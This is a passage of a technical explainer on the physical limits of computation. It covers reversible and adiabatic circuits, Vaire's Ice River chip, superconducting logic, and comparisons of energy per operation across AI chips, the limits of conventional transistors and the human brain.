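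The reversible machine can reduce its heat by running its devices more slowly. An operation that takes time t gives off heat proportional to 1/t, so each device gives off heat at a rate proportional to 1/t². A machine of width L has a number of devices proportional to L³, so its total heat rate is proportional to L³/t². Its surface can remove heat only at a rate proportional to L², so t must grow as √L. The machine's total speed then grows as L³/√L, or L^2.5, which is proportional to √(AV), where A is its surface area and V is its volume.

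For example, a cube 100 times as wide has a million times as many devices, but each reversible device has to run at a tenth of the speed.

A small machine may gain nothing from being reversible, because its heat can escape easily and irreversible devices may be faster. Frank calculated the depth of circuitry beyond which reversible devices are faster. Denser packing or lower resistance reduces this depth, and better cooling increases it. He estimated that a machine built from 1999 chips would have to cost billions of dollars before reversibility made it faster. If some proposed devices worked as predicted, however, any computer wider than about a thousandth of a millimetre would need to be reversible to be most efficient.

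### Whether any machine can do better

Frank also considered a *ballistic* machine, which would lose no energy and whose speed would grow with its volume. He knew of no law that prevented engineers from getting arbitrarily close to this, though he thought zero loss was probably impossible. Earley argued in 2020 that no machine above absolute zero can sustain such a speed, and that √(AV) is the best possible rate for any computer, quantum or classical.

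A coasting machine is extremely sensitive to disturbances. Bennett calculated that in a computer made of colliding billiard balls, the changing gravitational pull of turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise the balls' motion within a few hundred collisions. The machine would have to correct these errors, which gives off heat, and its surface limits how fast it can correct them, as with the ultimate laptop.

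For quantum machines, Earley's argument relies on checking for errors often. Just after a check, the chance of a new error grows with the square of the time, so checking twice as often gives a quarter as many errors per check and half as many per second. But the machine's energy limits how often it can check, according to the Margolus–Levitin bound. Combining this with the limit on how much heat the surface can remove gives a computing rate that grows as √(AV), where A is the surface area and V is the volume. If the chance of an error instead grows in proportion to time, more frequent checks don't help, and the rate grows only with the surface area.

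Earley's classical example is a *Brownian computer*, in which random collisions push molecules back and forth through the steps of a program. A chemical fuel makes forward moves slightly more likely. With a *bias* of 0.01, about 505 moves in every 1,000 go forward and 495 go backward, for a net gain of ten. Each net step gives off about 0.02 kT of heat, where T is again the temperature, compared with 0.69 kT for the Landauer limit. Doubling the bias doubles both the speed and the heat per step, just as halving the ramp time does in a circuit.

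With no bias, the machine would need no energy to move forward, but it would wander. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) explains that a program of a million steps would take around a trillion moves to reach its end. After that, the chance of finding the machine at the end at any given moment would be only about one in a million.

Earley gives the example of a sphere with a radius of one metre, full of particles ten nanometres wide that each make one move per second. It radiates 500 watts per square metre, which allows a bias of about 0.4 and roughly 1.8 × 10²⁴ net steps per second. With the same cooling at room temperature, an irreversible machine at the Landauer limit could erase about 2.2 × 10²⁴ bits per second, so the reversible machine has no advantage over it at this size. At a radius of ten metres, the reversible machine would be about 2.6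 times as fast as the irreversible one. Quicker particles help more, since a million moves per second would make the reversible machine 1,000 times as fast at either size.

The √(AV) limit assumes that each square metre of surface can carry only a limited amount of power in and heat out, that matter has a maximum density, and that the parts of the machine work independently. Earley also identified limits at large sizes. Radioactive decay and other internal faults occur throughout the volume, and repairing them gives off heat however slowly the machine runs. Beyond a certain size, this heat takes up all the cooling capacity, and the speed can again grow only with the surface area. External disturbances are easier to handle because they arrive through the surface. Gravity becomes a problem for a machine as dense as water at a radius of about 4 × 10¹¹ metres, nearly three times the distance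 from the Earth to the Sun. Anything larger would have to be a hollow shell to avoid collapsing into a black hole.

### Machines whose parts must communicate

If the parts of a problem are independent and space is unlimited, reversibility doesn't reduce the running time, because the designer can spread the processors far enough apart that each has its own cooling surface. Reversible machines have an advantage when the processors need to be close together to exchange messages.

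Frank analysed a cube of N × N × N processors in which each one needs results from its neighbours at every step. Moving the processors further apart makes more room for heat to escape but delays the messages. If the spacing is ℓ and each step takes as long as a message between neighbours, the step time is proportional to ℓ. A column of N irreversible processors then gives off heat at a rate proportional to N/ℓ, which has to leave through a cross-section of ℓ², so the spacing must grow at least in proportion to N^⅓. Reversible processors give off heat at a rate proportional to N/ℓ², so their spacing only has to grow in proportion to N^¼. Their steps can therefore be shorter, but only by a factor proportional to the twelfth root of N.

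The table shows Frank's results for a billion processors (N = 1,000), without constant factors:

| Distance each message travels | Irreversible time per step | Reversible time per step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the next processor | 10 | 5.6 | 1.8 times |
| √N processors (about 32) | 100 | 32 | 3.2 times |
| Across the machine | 1,000 | 1,000 | None |

Messages that have to cross the whole machine take so long that even an irreversible machine has time to shed its heat. *Realizable Circuit Complexity* (2025) likewise finds that heat reinforces the scaling limits set by geometry but does not change them.

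These results are for programs that are naturally reversible, but Frank found that the advantage remains when irreversible programs are converted by Bennett's checkpoint method. If the processors fill a large enough cube and exchange messages with their neighbours, a reversible machine can simulate an irreversible one faster than the irreversible one can run. The extra memory needed grows so slowly with the size of the machine that he treated it as constant.

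Frank assumed that messages travel without loss and that neighbouring processors stay in step. In the second part of the series, Earley showed that keeping independent processors in step can remove the advantage. Suppose two wagons on crossing tracks can pass the junction only together. Each wagon drifts back and forth with a slight forward bias, b. If one arrives first, it can't wait, because waiting is irreversible. Someone running the motion backwards couldn't tell how long the wagon had stood there. So it drifts away and comes back. Each wagon has a chance of about b of being at the junction, so the chance that both are there is about b². With a bias of 0.01, an ordinary step takes about 100 moves and a meeting takes about 10,000.

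The bias in a large machine is proportional to √(A/V), so b² is proportional to A/V. If all the processors had to communicate at every step, the total rate would be proportional to V × A/V = A, as in an irreversible machine. Earley suggests letting only a few processors communicate at a time, so that each gets a larger share of the available energy. Gates that share a power-clock, an oscillating supply that drives and times them, move together, so they don't need to wait for one another.

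Sharing memory causes a similar problem, which Earley analysed in the third part. When processors take blank memory units from a common pool, each further unit takes more energy to extract as the pool empties. With a bias b of 0.01, the small push behind each step can change the amount in the pool by only about 2 per cent. Earley's solution is for processors to save up energy over many steps until they have enough for the exchange, but this slows each exchange by a factor of about 1/b.

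### The least heat of a fast operation

*Finite-time Landauer principle* (2020) extends the link between speed and heat to erasure. It shows that erasing a bit in a limited time takes at least kT ln 2 of work plus an amount inversely proportional to the time. This extra work is larger when the physical states that store the bit are more spread out. But *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) cites measurements on working memory cells in which the heat rose in proportion to the time taken. Leakage would have this effect, so the cells may have been running below the speed that minimizes heat.

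Erasing a bit may also take some minimum time. Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022), in *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling*, studied a bit stored as the presence or absence of a single particle, such as an electron, in one energy level. Their result suggests a minimum of about ħ/kT, or about 25 femtoseconds at room temperature. The same expression determines how fast each bit in the ultimate laptop can flip.

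*Minimally dissipative multi-bit logical operations* (Klinger, 2025) shows that faster or more accurate operations on several bits must dissipate more energy. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues, 2026) studies the same trade-off in computers that use random physical motion to draw samples from a probability distribution.

The arrangement of a circuit's gates also affects the minimum heat it must give off. Condon and colleagues calculate the part of this heat that exceeds the Landauer limit and that nobody can recover even in principle. Their circuits erase their inputs and all intermediate results. To work out whether 1,024 random bits are all 1, a circuit can combine the bits in pairs with AND gates, then combine the results in pairs, and so on for ten layers. It can also go through the bits one by one, which takes 1,023 steps. The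 unrecoverable heat of the pairwise design grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while that of the one-by-one design stays below a fixed amount however many inputs there are.

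## Reversible circuits and the chips built so far

An ordinary chip has a constant-voltage supply and a separate clock signal that keeps its parts in step. In an adiabatic chip, the power-clocks do both jobs. Boyd Watkins of Philco-Ford investigated circuits of this kind in 1967. Engineers have since become good at reducing the losses in the gates, but they have had much more trouble producing the power-clocks efficiently.

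### One cycle of an adiabatic gate

A gate's output is a wire that should charge to a voltage V if the answer is 1 and stay at 0 if the answer is 0. Łukowski and colleagues divide each cycle of the power-clock into four parts:

- *Evaluate.* The power-clock rises from 0 to V. If the answer is 1, the gate's transistors connect the output wire to the power-clock, and the wire charges along with it.
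- *Hold.* The power-clock stays at V while the next gate uses the output.
- *Recover.* The power-clock falls to 0, and the charge on the wire flows back into it.
- *Wait.* The power-clock stays at 0 while new inputs arrive.

A chain of gates needs four power-clocks, each a quarter of a cycle behind the last, so that one gate holds its output steady while the next evaluates.

This timing obeys the two rules of adiabatic circuits, that no transistor turns on with a voltage across it or off while current flows through it. A gate's inputs come from the gate before it, which runs a quarter of a cycle ahead. The inputs therefore rise while the gate is waiting, when the wire and the power-clock are both at 0, and fall while the gate is holding, when both are at V and no current flows.

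But this also means the inputs are gone by the time the gate has to recover its charge, and the transistors that charged the wire are off. Another switch has to reconnect the wire to the power-clock, but only if the wire is charged. If the wire were at 0, the switch would turn on with the full voltage across it. So the switch needs a control signal that depends on the wire's value.

### Frank's 2LAL

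Frank's design, *two-level adiabatic logic* (2LAL), takes this signal from the next wire in the chain. Its switches are pairs of transistors of opposite types, because each type alone conducts poorly at one end of the voltage range. The simplest 2LAL circuit is a *shift register*, which passes bits along a row of wires. Two switches connect each wire to its power-clock. The previous wire controls one and the next wire controls the other.

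The table follows a 1 through three neighbouring wires:

| Quarter of cycle | Wire A | Wire B | Wire C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises to V | At 0 | At 0 |
| 2 | At V | Rises (A's signal turned its switch on) | At 0 |
| 3 | Falls (B's signal turned its switch on) | At V | Rises (B's signal turned its switch on) |
| 4 | At 0 | Falls (C's signal turned its switch on) | At V |

The register copies the bit from A to B, then uses the copy to clear A, just as a second controlled-NOT clears a copied bit. If the bit is 0, all three wires stay at 0 and none of the switches turn on.

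An AND gate is harder to clear. Two switches in a row, controlled by inputs A and B, can charge an output wire when both inputs are 1. But an output of 0 can't control the recovery of the inputs' charge, because A, B or neither might be charged. The circuit has to keep copies of A and B with the output, as a Toffoli gate does, until later gates can clear them.

### What it costs to erase a bit

If a designer saves space by discarding the copies, the only way to return wire A to 0 is to connect it to ground, which turns all its stored energy, ½CV², into heat however slowly the circuit runs. For a wire with a capacitance of one femtofarad (10⁻¹⁵ farads) at one volt, the loss is 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, about 170,000 times the Landauer limit at room temperature.

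Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, uses this to answer a common objection to reversible logic. Chip designers often argue that the heat from erasing information doesn't matter because switching a wire takes about a million times more energy than the Landauer limit. That is true of conventional chips, but in an adiabatic chip each erased bit dissipates the full switching energy, because the charge cannot return to the supply. Reversible logic therefore starts to save energy about six orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit.

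Many adiabatic designs avoid the extra logic by accepting a smaller loss. The family that Łukowski and colleagues studied, *positive feedback adiabatic logic*, gives each gate two output wires, one for the answer and one for its opposite. The wire at 0 keeps on a transistor that connects the charged wire to the power-clock, so charge can return without help from the next gate. But the transistor conducts only while the power-clock is above a threshold voltage, and the charge left on the wire after that drains to ground. With a threshold of 0.3 volts, the circuit would lose 9 per cent of the stored energy with a one-volt power-clock and 25 per cent with a 0.6-volt one, however slowly it ran.

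### S2LAL

2LAL has no threshold loss, but a wire that carries a 0 is sometimes connected to nothing. Leakage and the changing voltages of neighbouring wires can then shift its voltage away from the 0 level. When its switch next turns on, there is a voltage across the switch, so some energy turns into heat.

At Sandia, Frank and his colleagues designed static 2LAL (S2LAL), a version that always keeps every wire connected to a steady voltage or a power-clock. It needs eight power-clocks and eight ramps per cycle, where 2LAL needs four of each. Sandia describes a new logic family from this work as "perfectly adiabatic". This means the design never breaks the two rules, though its transistors still leak and have resistance.

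### Tests of the gates

Most tests of reversible logic have used shift registers, which need no logic beyond copying and clearing. Sandia National Laboratories used an old 180-nanometre process to make a 2LAL chip two millimetres across, with a 720-stage shift register. The aim was to test whether it worked and measure how much energy it lost.

Another team put tiny thermometers on a chip and measured the heat from an adiabatic shift register directly. The register gave off up to 82 per cent less heat when operated reversibly than when it erased its bits, which matched the theory. The comparison is useful because both measurements used the same circuit.

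In 2022 slides, the firm Zettaflops said that measured reversible shift registers lose 10 to 1,000 times less energy than conventional circuits made with the same transistors. The range is wide because the saving depends on the clock speed, and Thornton warns that an energy figure for an adiabatic circuit means little without the speed at which it was obtained. Zettaflops proposed using the circuits to control quantum computers, where measuring a qubit takes about 1,000 times as long as a conventional logic step, so slow logic would be fast enough.

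### The 16-nanometre study

Chips made with newer processes have smaller transistors and run faster, and it was unclear whether adiabatic logic would still save energy in them. Łukowski and colleagues simulated a set of gates in a 16-nanometre process and compared each with its conventional equivalent. They found these largest savings:

| Circuit | Transistors | Conventional energy ÷ adiabatic energy | Clock frequency |
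|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer (copies a bit) | 6 | 5.2 | 100 MHz |
| AND | 8 | 3.7 | 100 MHz |
| Exclusive or | 12 | 3.6 | 100 MHz |
| Two-bit multiplier | 66 | 4.9 | 100 MHz |
| Four-bit comparator | 190 | 2.1 | 500 MHz |

The gates used less energy than conventional ones wherever they worked, and the buffer worked at up to about 8 gigahertz. The savings were largest at low frequencies and high voltages. The comparator did worst, partly because complicated gates trap charge between their transistors. Half of its 22 gates are buffers that only delay signals to keep them in step with the right power-clock.

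The simulations showed an energy loss that earlier papers on this type of logic had not described. Both output wires of a gate start to charge at the beginning of each cycle, and the charge on the wrong one then drains to ground.

The fivefold saving assumes, among other things, that the conventional gates switch in every cycle. A conventional wire uses switching energy only when its value changes, whereas an adiabatic gate charges one of its two output wires in every cycle. If a conventional gate switched in fewer than about one cycle in five, it would use less energy than the adiabatic buffer, even at the buffer's most favourable setting. Adiabatic logic therefore suits circuits that are always busy. The simulations also left out the resistance and capacitance of the wiring in a finished layout.

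The power-clock is a bigger problem, because generating it could easily use up whatever energy the gates save. The team designed an oscillator to produce all four power-clocks at about 3 gigahertz. The buffer used almost the same energy with it as with an ideal power-clock, but that comparison covers only the energy the gate takes from the power-clock. The oscillator itself uses 835 microwatts at 0.8 volts, or about 280 femtojoules per cycle. It could drive 256 buffers on each power-clock before its signals became badly distorted. Shared among those 1,024 buffers, that is about 0.27 femtojoules each, nearly three times the 0.1 femtojoules that a buffer loses at its best combination of speed and energy.

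### Design tools

Engineers design conventional chips with software that turns a description of the logic into a layout, but adiabatic designers have mostly worked by hand. Thornton found few automatic tools for them and none designed directly for low energy. Alwin Zulehner, Frank and Robert Wille had earlier written a program that could turn a logic function into a 2LAL circuit, but they judged its results by the number of switches, the number of power-clocks and the program's running time.

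Thornton's program RENESIS converts an ordinary circuit design into reversible logic, then builds it from the gates of one of eight adiabatic families. After each change, it checks that the circuit still computes the same function. It keeps the change only if doing so reduces the estimated energy lost in switching or in erasure without increasing the other.

Conventional design tools try to save energy by making wires switch less often, but this helps little in adiabatic circuits, where the power-clock charges the wires in every cycle. The number of transistors each signal controls matters more, since each one adds capacitance. A circuit with more gates can therefore use less energy than a smaller one.

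Thornton tested RENESIS on circuits that hadn't been used to develop it. Additional rounds of optimisation improved 15 out of 19, typically by about 9 per cent. These gains are relative to RENESIS's own standard output, so they don't show how the circuits would compare with conventional ones. The estimates also leave out the generation of the power-clocks. Thornton doesn't expect such circuits to replace general-purpose processors and suggests using them for repetitive tasks instead, such as the arithmetic in an accelerator chip with conventional control logic.

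### Vaire's Ice River chip

Rodolfo Rosini and Hannah Earley founded Vaire Computing in London in 2021. Its first test chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic with a *resonator*, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth between a coil and the capacitance of the chip's wires. According to FirstPrinciples, Frank had patented a resonator of this kind the year before he joined Vaire.

Reported energy savings for the chip range from 30 to 50 per cent. Most of the difference disappears when simulated figures are separated from measured ones, and figures for the coil from figures for the logic.

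Vaire's white paper, *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing*, defines the company's measure, the *recovery factor*, as the energy that the logic handles in a cycle divided by the energy lost in that cycle. A conventional circuit has a factor of 1 because it loses all of that energy. A circuit with a factor of 2 recovers half. The share recovered is 1 − 1/(recovery factor). The paper doesn't report any results from Ice River.

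| Part of the chip | Recovery factor | Share of energy recovered | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonator | 2 | 50% | Simulation |
| Resonator driving an array of capacitors | 1.77 | 44% | Measurement |
| Resonator driving an adder | 1.41 | 29% | Measurement |

The 50 per cent figure came first, and Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune in May 2025 that initial tests had shown it. But Clarke, in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, reported that it was a prediction from simulations and that Vaire was still waiting for the chip. BeBeez's *Vaire Computing tapes out demo chip* (2025) adds that, according to Vaire, the figure covered only the resonator and excluded significant overheads.

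The measured factors appear in Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, a summary of a report in EE Times. One of the summary's headings misstates the factor of 1.77 as a 177-fold gain. The summary also dates the results to March 2025, whereas Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* puts the tests in August 2025. The Science News article reports a saving of about 30 per cent compared with a regular chip doing the same computation, which matches the factor for the adder.

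The measured factors were relative to a conventional driver that sent a square wave, which jumps between 0 and V, to the same kind of load. The results therefore show that the resonator recovers energy at a data rate of 500 megahertz in an ordinary 22-nanometre process, but not that Ice River's adder uses less energy than the best conventional adder. Such an adder would need fewer transistors, and its wires would not switch in every cycle. Earley told Clarke that the team had concentrated on the resonator and deliberately kept the logic simple and unoptimised. For the second chip, the team planned to focus on the logic, to compete with conventional chips on power, performance and area.

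Vaire aims to build an AI processor nearly 4,000 times as energy-efficient as conventional ones, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*. FirstPrinciples describes the figure as a theoretical estimate and reports that Vaire plans a competitive chip for 2027 or 2028. Boing Boing (2025), citing IEEE Spectrum, says that Earley expects the 4,000-fold gain over the next 10 to 15 years. If the gain came entirely from recovering energy, the chip could lose no more than 0.025 per cent of its switching energy in each cycle, whereas Ice River's adder loses 71 per cent. Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, wrote in April 2026 that the company's early chips were proofs of concept and not for sale.

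### The inductor problem

DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen programmes that have made adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but no programme went on to make one complex enough to sell. DeBenedictis, who works at Zettaflops, describes an "infinite loop" in which critics of each project listed problems such as leakage, extra area and immature design tools, and the next team to seek funding presented the same problems as acceptable risks.

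DeBenedictis blames the inductors, the coils that store the energy while it is outside the logic circuits. An adiabatic chip draws about as much current as a conventional chip with the same function, because its wires take in as much charge. All of the adiabatic chip's switching energy passes through the coils every cycle, and their resistance turns some of it into heat.

Engineers rate a coil by its *quality factor*, Q, which is 2π times the energy stored divided by the energy lost per cycle. If the voltage on the wires swings smoothly between 0 and V, the most energy they hold relative to the midpoint is ½C(V/2)², or CV²/8. The loss per cycle is 2π/Q times that, or πCV²/4Q. A conventional circuit would lose CV² charging and discharging the same wires once. Even if everything else were perfect, the adiabatic circuit could therefore be at most about 1.3Q times as efficient. DeBenedictis takes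 the limit to be Q.

To estimate Q, DeBenedictis imagined converting a conventional one-square-centimetre chip that uses 100 watts at 1 gigahertz. Zigzag copper coils laid over the logic would have a Q of about 6, and spiral coils about 13. These figures are optimistic because the calculation treats the coils as if they were in a vacuum. By a common rule of thumb, a new technology must be ten times better to displace an established one, and the transistors' own losses would use up most of the margin. Most earlier projects put their coils outside the chip, where there is more room for good ones. But each power-clock of a 100-watt chip carries tens of amperes, and the wires that distribute this current lose energy too.

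Frank had also identified the power supply as the main commercial obstacle to earlier adiabatic circuits. The list of articles on Vaire's website, which runs to September 2026, includes no reply to DeBenedictis. The company's practical answer is its resonator, for which it designed custom coils, according to the software company Cadence. Ice River's measured factors of 1.41 and 1.77 are well below DeBenedictis's limits for copper coils, so they don't test his argument. A 4,000-fold gain would test it, because by his measure it would require coils with a Q of about 4,000.

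### Superconducting coils

DeBenedictis proposes replacing copper with *kinetic inductors*, thin superconducting strips that store energy mainly in the motion of their electrons. An ordinary coil stores energy in a magnetic field that spreads around it, so neighbouring coils disturb each other. Kinetic inductors can sit much closer together, and they have no ordinary resistance.

The current a superconductor can carry limits how much energy each layer can hold. Based on figures from an existing manufacturing process, one layer can pass about 2.7 watts per square centimetre back and forth at 1 gigahertz. This is enough for Horse Ridge, a chip four millimetres square that controls qubits and uses between 10 and 165 milliwatts. A layer of the same area could handle 425 milliwatts.

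It is far too little for AI. DeBenedictis estimates that converting a high-end AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's B200, would take hundreds of layers. He suggests making them the way manufacturers make flash memory, by stacking many layers without a matching increase in expensive patterning steps.

A refrigerator would also have to remove the remaining heat. In DeBenedictis's simulation of a reversible circuit with its power supply, about 1/30 of the energy became heat in each cycle. At 4.2 kelvin, the 71-fold penalty of even a perfect refrigerator outweighs a 30-fold saving. Transistors can work at a lower voltage when cold, and reducing it from 1 volt to 0.4 would cut the switching energy by another factor of about six. With a perfect refrigerator, the chip would then be about 2.6 times as energy-efficient as the original. Real refrigerators are much less efficient, so the advantage would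 probably disappear.

Some superconductors work at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, where the ideal cooling penalty is only about fourfold. DeBenedictis cites a spiral coil, built from one of these materials for a quantum computer, that has a Q of 1,172.

These objections don't apply to the chips that control qubits, which have to be cold anyway. The less power these chips dissipate, the less heat the refrigerator has to remove, and the smooth power-clocks should disturb the qubits less than the sudden switching of conventional logic does. DeBenedictis considers these controllers one of the first likely commercial uses of reversible logic, but he doesn't claim that it will replace conventional chips in general.

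### Superconducting logic

The gates can also be superconducting. A *quantum flux parametron* is a small superconducting loop that stores a bit in the direction of its current. It contains *Josephson junctions*, thin barriers that superconducting current can cross. A control current changes the loop's energy landscape from one valley to two, and a weak input signal determines which valley the loop settles into. Very little energy is lost because the change is gradual.

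In 2019, Naoki Takeuchi and colleagues in Japan reported an eight-bit adder of this type that lost about 24 kT per junction. At 4.2 kelvin this is 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, half the Landauer limit at room temperature. Like the superconducting memory bit, the adder needs a refrigerator, and even a perfect one would raise the heat released into the room to about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per junction, or 35 times the room-temperature limit. Sandia puts the energy on the gate of the smallest transistors in leading chips at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, some 50 times that heat. But each logic gate needs several junctions, and a real refrigerator would add much more heat.

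These circuits must still give off heat when they erase information. Tang, Ray and Crutchfield (2026), in *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation*, simulated a pair of linked parametrons with four valleys, one for each of the states 00, 01, 10 and 11. In one operation, a device in state 10 slides into the valley for 00, while the other three states stay unchanged. The first bit then holds the AND of the two original bits.

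The operation merges two of the four equally likely states, so the least heat it could release is 0.35 kT. In the simulation it took an average of 53.6 kT of work, about 150 times as much. Nearly all of this came from the one input in four that slides downhill and turns its kinetic energy into heat. The slope has to be fairly steep because the barriers that protect the other states must stay about 50 kT high.

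In their improved version, when the second bit is 1, the device's momentum carries it across to the opposite valley, which flips the first bit without erasing anything. When the second bit is 0, the operation sets the first bit to 1. This operation is NAND, the opposite of AND, and any computer can be built from NAND gates alone. In the simulations, this version was faster and made fewer errors than the original, without using more energy.

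## How far today's computers are from the physical limits

Almost every computer still turns its signal energy into heat at each step. How much computers could improve depends on the limit we compare them with. Conventional transistors could perhaps become a few hundred times more efficient. Present energy use is up to several million times the Landauer limit. The ultimate laptop would be about 10³² times as fast as a present-day chip of similar mass.

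### The energy of one arithmetic operation

AI chips make a good benchmark because their manufacturers publish both speed and power. NVIDIA sells its 2026 AI chip, the Rubin graphics processing unit (GPU), in racks of 72. A rack can perform up to 1.26 × 10¹⁸ additions or multiplications of 8-bit numbers per second. NVIDIA designs it for 227 kilowatts at its highest power setting. Dividing the power by the speed gives 1.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules per arithmetic operation.

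Other ways of counting give slightly lower figures. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* puts the power of a single GPU at 2.3 kilowatts, which gives 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ joules without the rest of the rack. NVIDIA advertises a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 GPUs, which gives 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules with cooling included. But those GPUs would fill about 556 racks, which would need 126 megawatts at the highest setting, so the site couldn't run them all at full power. All three figures assume peak speed, which real programs rarely reach.

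Precision affects the energy per operation more than the method of counting does. The same rack uses 7.9 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation on 16-bit numbers and 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ on 4-bit numbers.

Today's computers use much of their energy to move data. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists typical figures for modern chips made with CMOS, the standard technology. A 16-bit arithmetic operation takes about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules. Sending a single bit across the chip takes four times as much, and fetching one from main memory takes over 30 times as much.

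### How many bits it erases

To compare these figures with the Landauer limit, we need to know how many bits an arithmetic operation erases. An 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it seems to lose about 8 bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate results. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (2025) similarly assigns 16 erased bits to each 16-bit operation.

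These estimates compare inputs with outputs. Frank warned against this because a circuit erases whatever it overwrites. We can count the overwritten bits from the gates in a 4-bit multiplier that Ho and colleagues describe. It has 16 AND gates, 8 full adders (which add three bits) of five gates each, and 4 half adders (which add two) of two gates each, for a total of 64 gates. The same layout for 8-bit numbers needs 320 gates, and adding the product to a 32-bit running total takes another 160. The multiplication and the addition together use 480 gates, or 240 per arithmetic operation.

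Each gate overwrites the bit on its output wire, so a conventional chip erases up to 240 bits per arithmetic operation. At 300 kelvin, the Landauer limit is 6.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules for 240 bits and 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules for 10 bits. To erase only 10 bits, the chip would have to uncompute the intermediate results inside the multiplier, which would take a good deal of reversible logic. Forethought nonetheless presents its 10-bit figure as the limit for non-reversible computing.

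The minimum heat could be even lower. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (2026) considers a model that multiplies each input by a fixed, known number. Anyone who knows that number can recover the input from the output, so the minimum heat is close to zero. Rounding the result or combining many inputs into one output without keeping the inputs loses some information.

A chip that erased 240 bits would also need far more energy than the Landauer limit if it discarded its signals in the ordinary way. Frank considers 100 kT a comfortable signal energy, which is 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. If all 240 gates discarded that much, one arithmetic operation would take 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. Some outputs don't change from one operation to the next, so the chip would actually use somewhat less.

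### The practical floor for conventional transistors

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient conventional chips could become if engineers optimised everything for energy. They considered 4-bit arithmetic, because lower precision takes less energy, and assumed that chips would keep discarding their signal energy.

In their model, switching a transistor takes at least 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules. To estimate how many transistors must switch, they started with a 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300. Typically about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in each clock cycle, so they took 30 as the minimum. Their maximum was 3,000, because real chips need extra circuitry to control the arithmetic. An H100, NVIDIA's leading GPU in 2023, has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, whereas a bare multiplier would need roughly 4,800. Even if only a third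 of the H100's transistors are used for 16-bit arithmetic, that is ten times as many as the bare multiplier needs.

The chip also uses energy to charge the wires between the transistors. This energy depends on the wires' length, capacitance per metre and the square of the voltage. Ho and colleagues gave each of these a range and repeatedly drew random values from those ranges. They left out leakage because they found it negligible at the voltages they considered.

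The geometric mean of Ho and colleagues' results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule at 4 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. They assumed that energy grows with the square of the precision, which gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule at 16 bits, 207 times the efficiency of the H100. They summarize the remaining room for improvement as 50 to 1,000 times.

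At 8 bits, the same rule gives 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, or 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, about 210 times less than the Rubin rack uses. The rule is only approximate. Rubin is 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, close to the expected factor of four, but only twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so the gap between the rack and the floor widens to about 420 times at 4 bits.

### The human brain

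The brain runs on about 20 watts. To compare it with a chip, we need to know how much arithmetic the chip would need to do the same work, and estimates vary by many orders of magnitude.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith estimated how much arithmetic would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can, given the right software. This is not the number of operations the brain performs, and a more efficient program might need fewer. He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second was more likely than not to be enough, and he put the chance that more than 10²¹ were needed at under 10 per cent.

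The main estimate is based on the number of signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, connected by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith thought it most plausible that each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times per second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per signal gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He expected the operations needed for learning and for determining when each neuron fires to fall within the same range.

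A second approach estimates the arithmetic needed to imitate one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought the retina's job would take 10⁹ calculations per second, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately use far more arithmetic, and scaling those up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith gave these figures less weight, since the networks may use much more arithmetic than the job requires and the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

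The Landauer limit gives an upper bound on the arithmetic needed to match the brain. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts can erase at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If matching the brain took more operations per second than that, the brain would have to erase less than one bit, on average, for the equivalent of each operation. Carlsmith found this argument persuasive but not conclusive.

At 10¹⁵ operations per second, the brain uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, a ninth of what the Rubin rack uses. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second, it is about 900 times as efficient as the rack, and if it performs 10¹³, the rack is about 11 times as efficient as the brain. A single Rubin GPU performs 17 times as many 8-bit operations per second as Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, though it uses about 115 times the brain's power. A computer would also need enough memory,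 and fast enough access to it, to use all that arithmetic.

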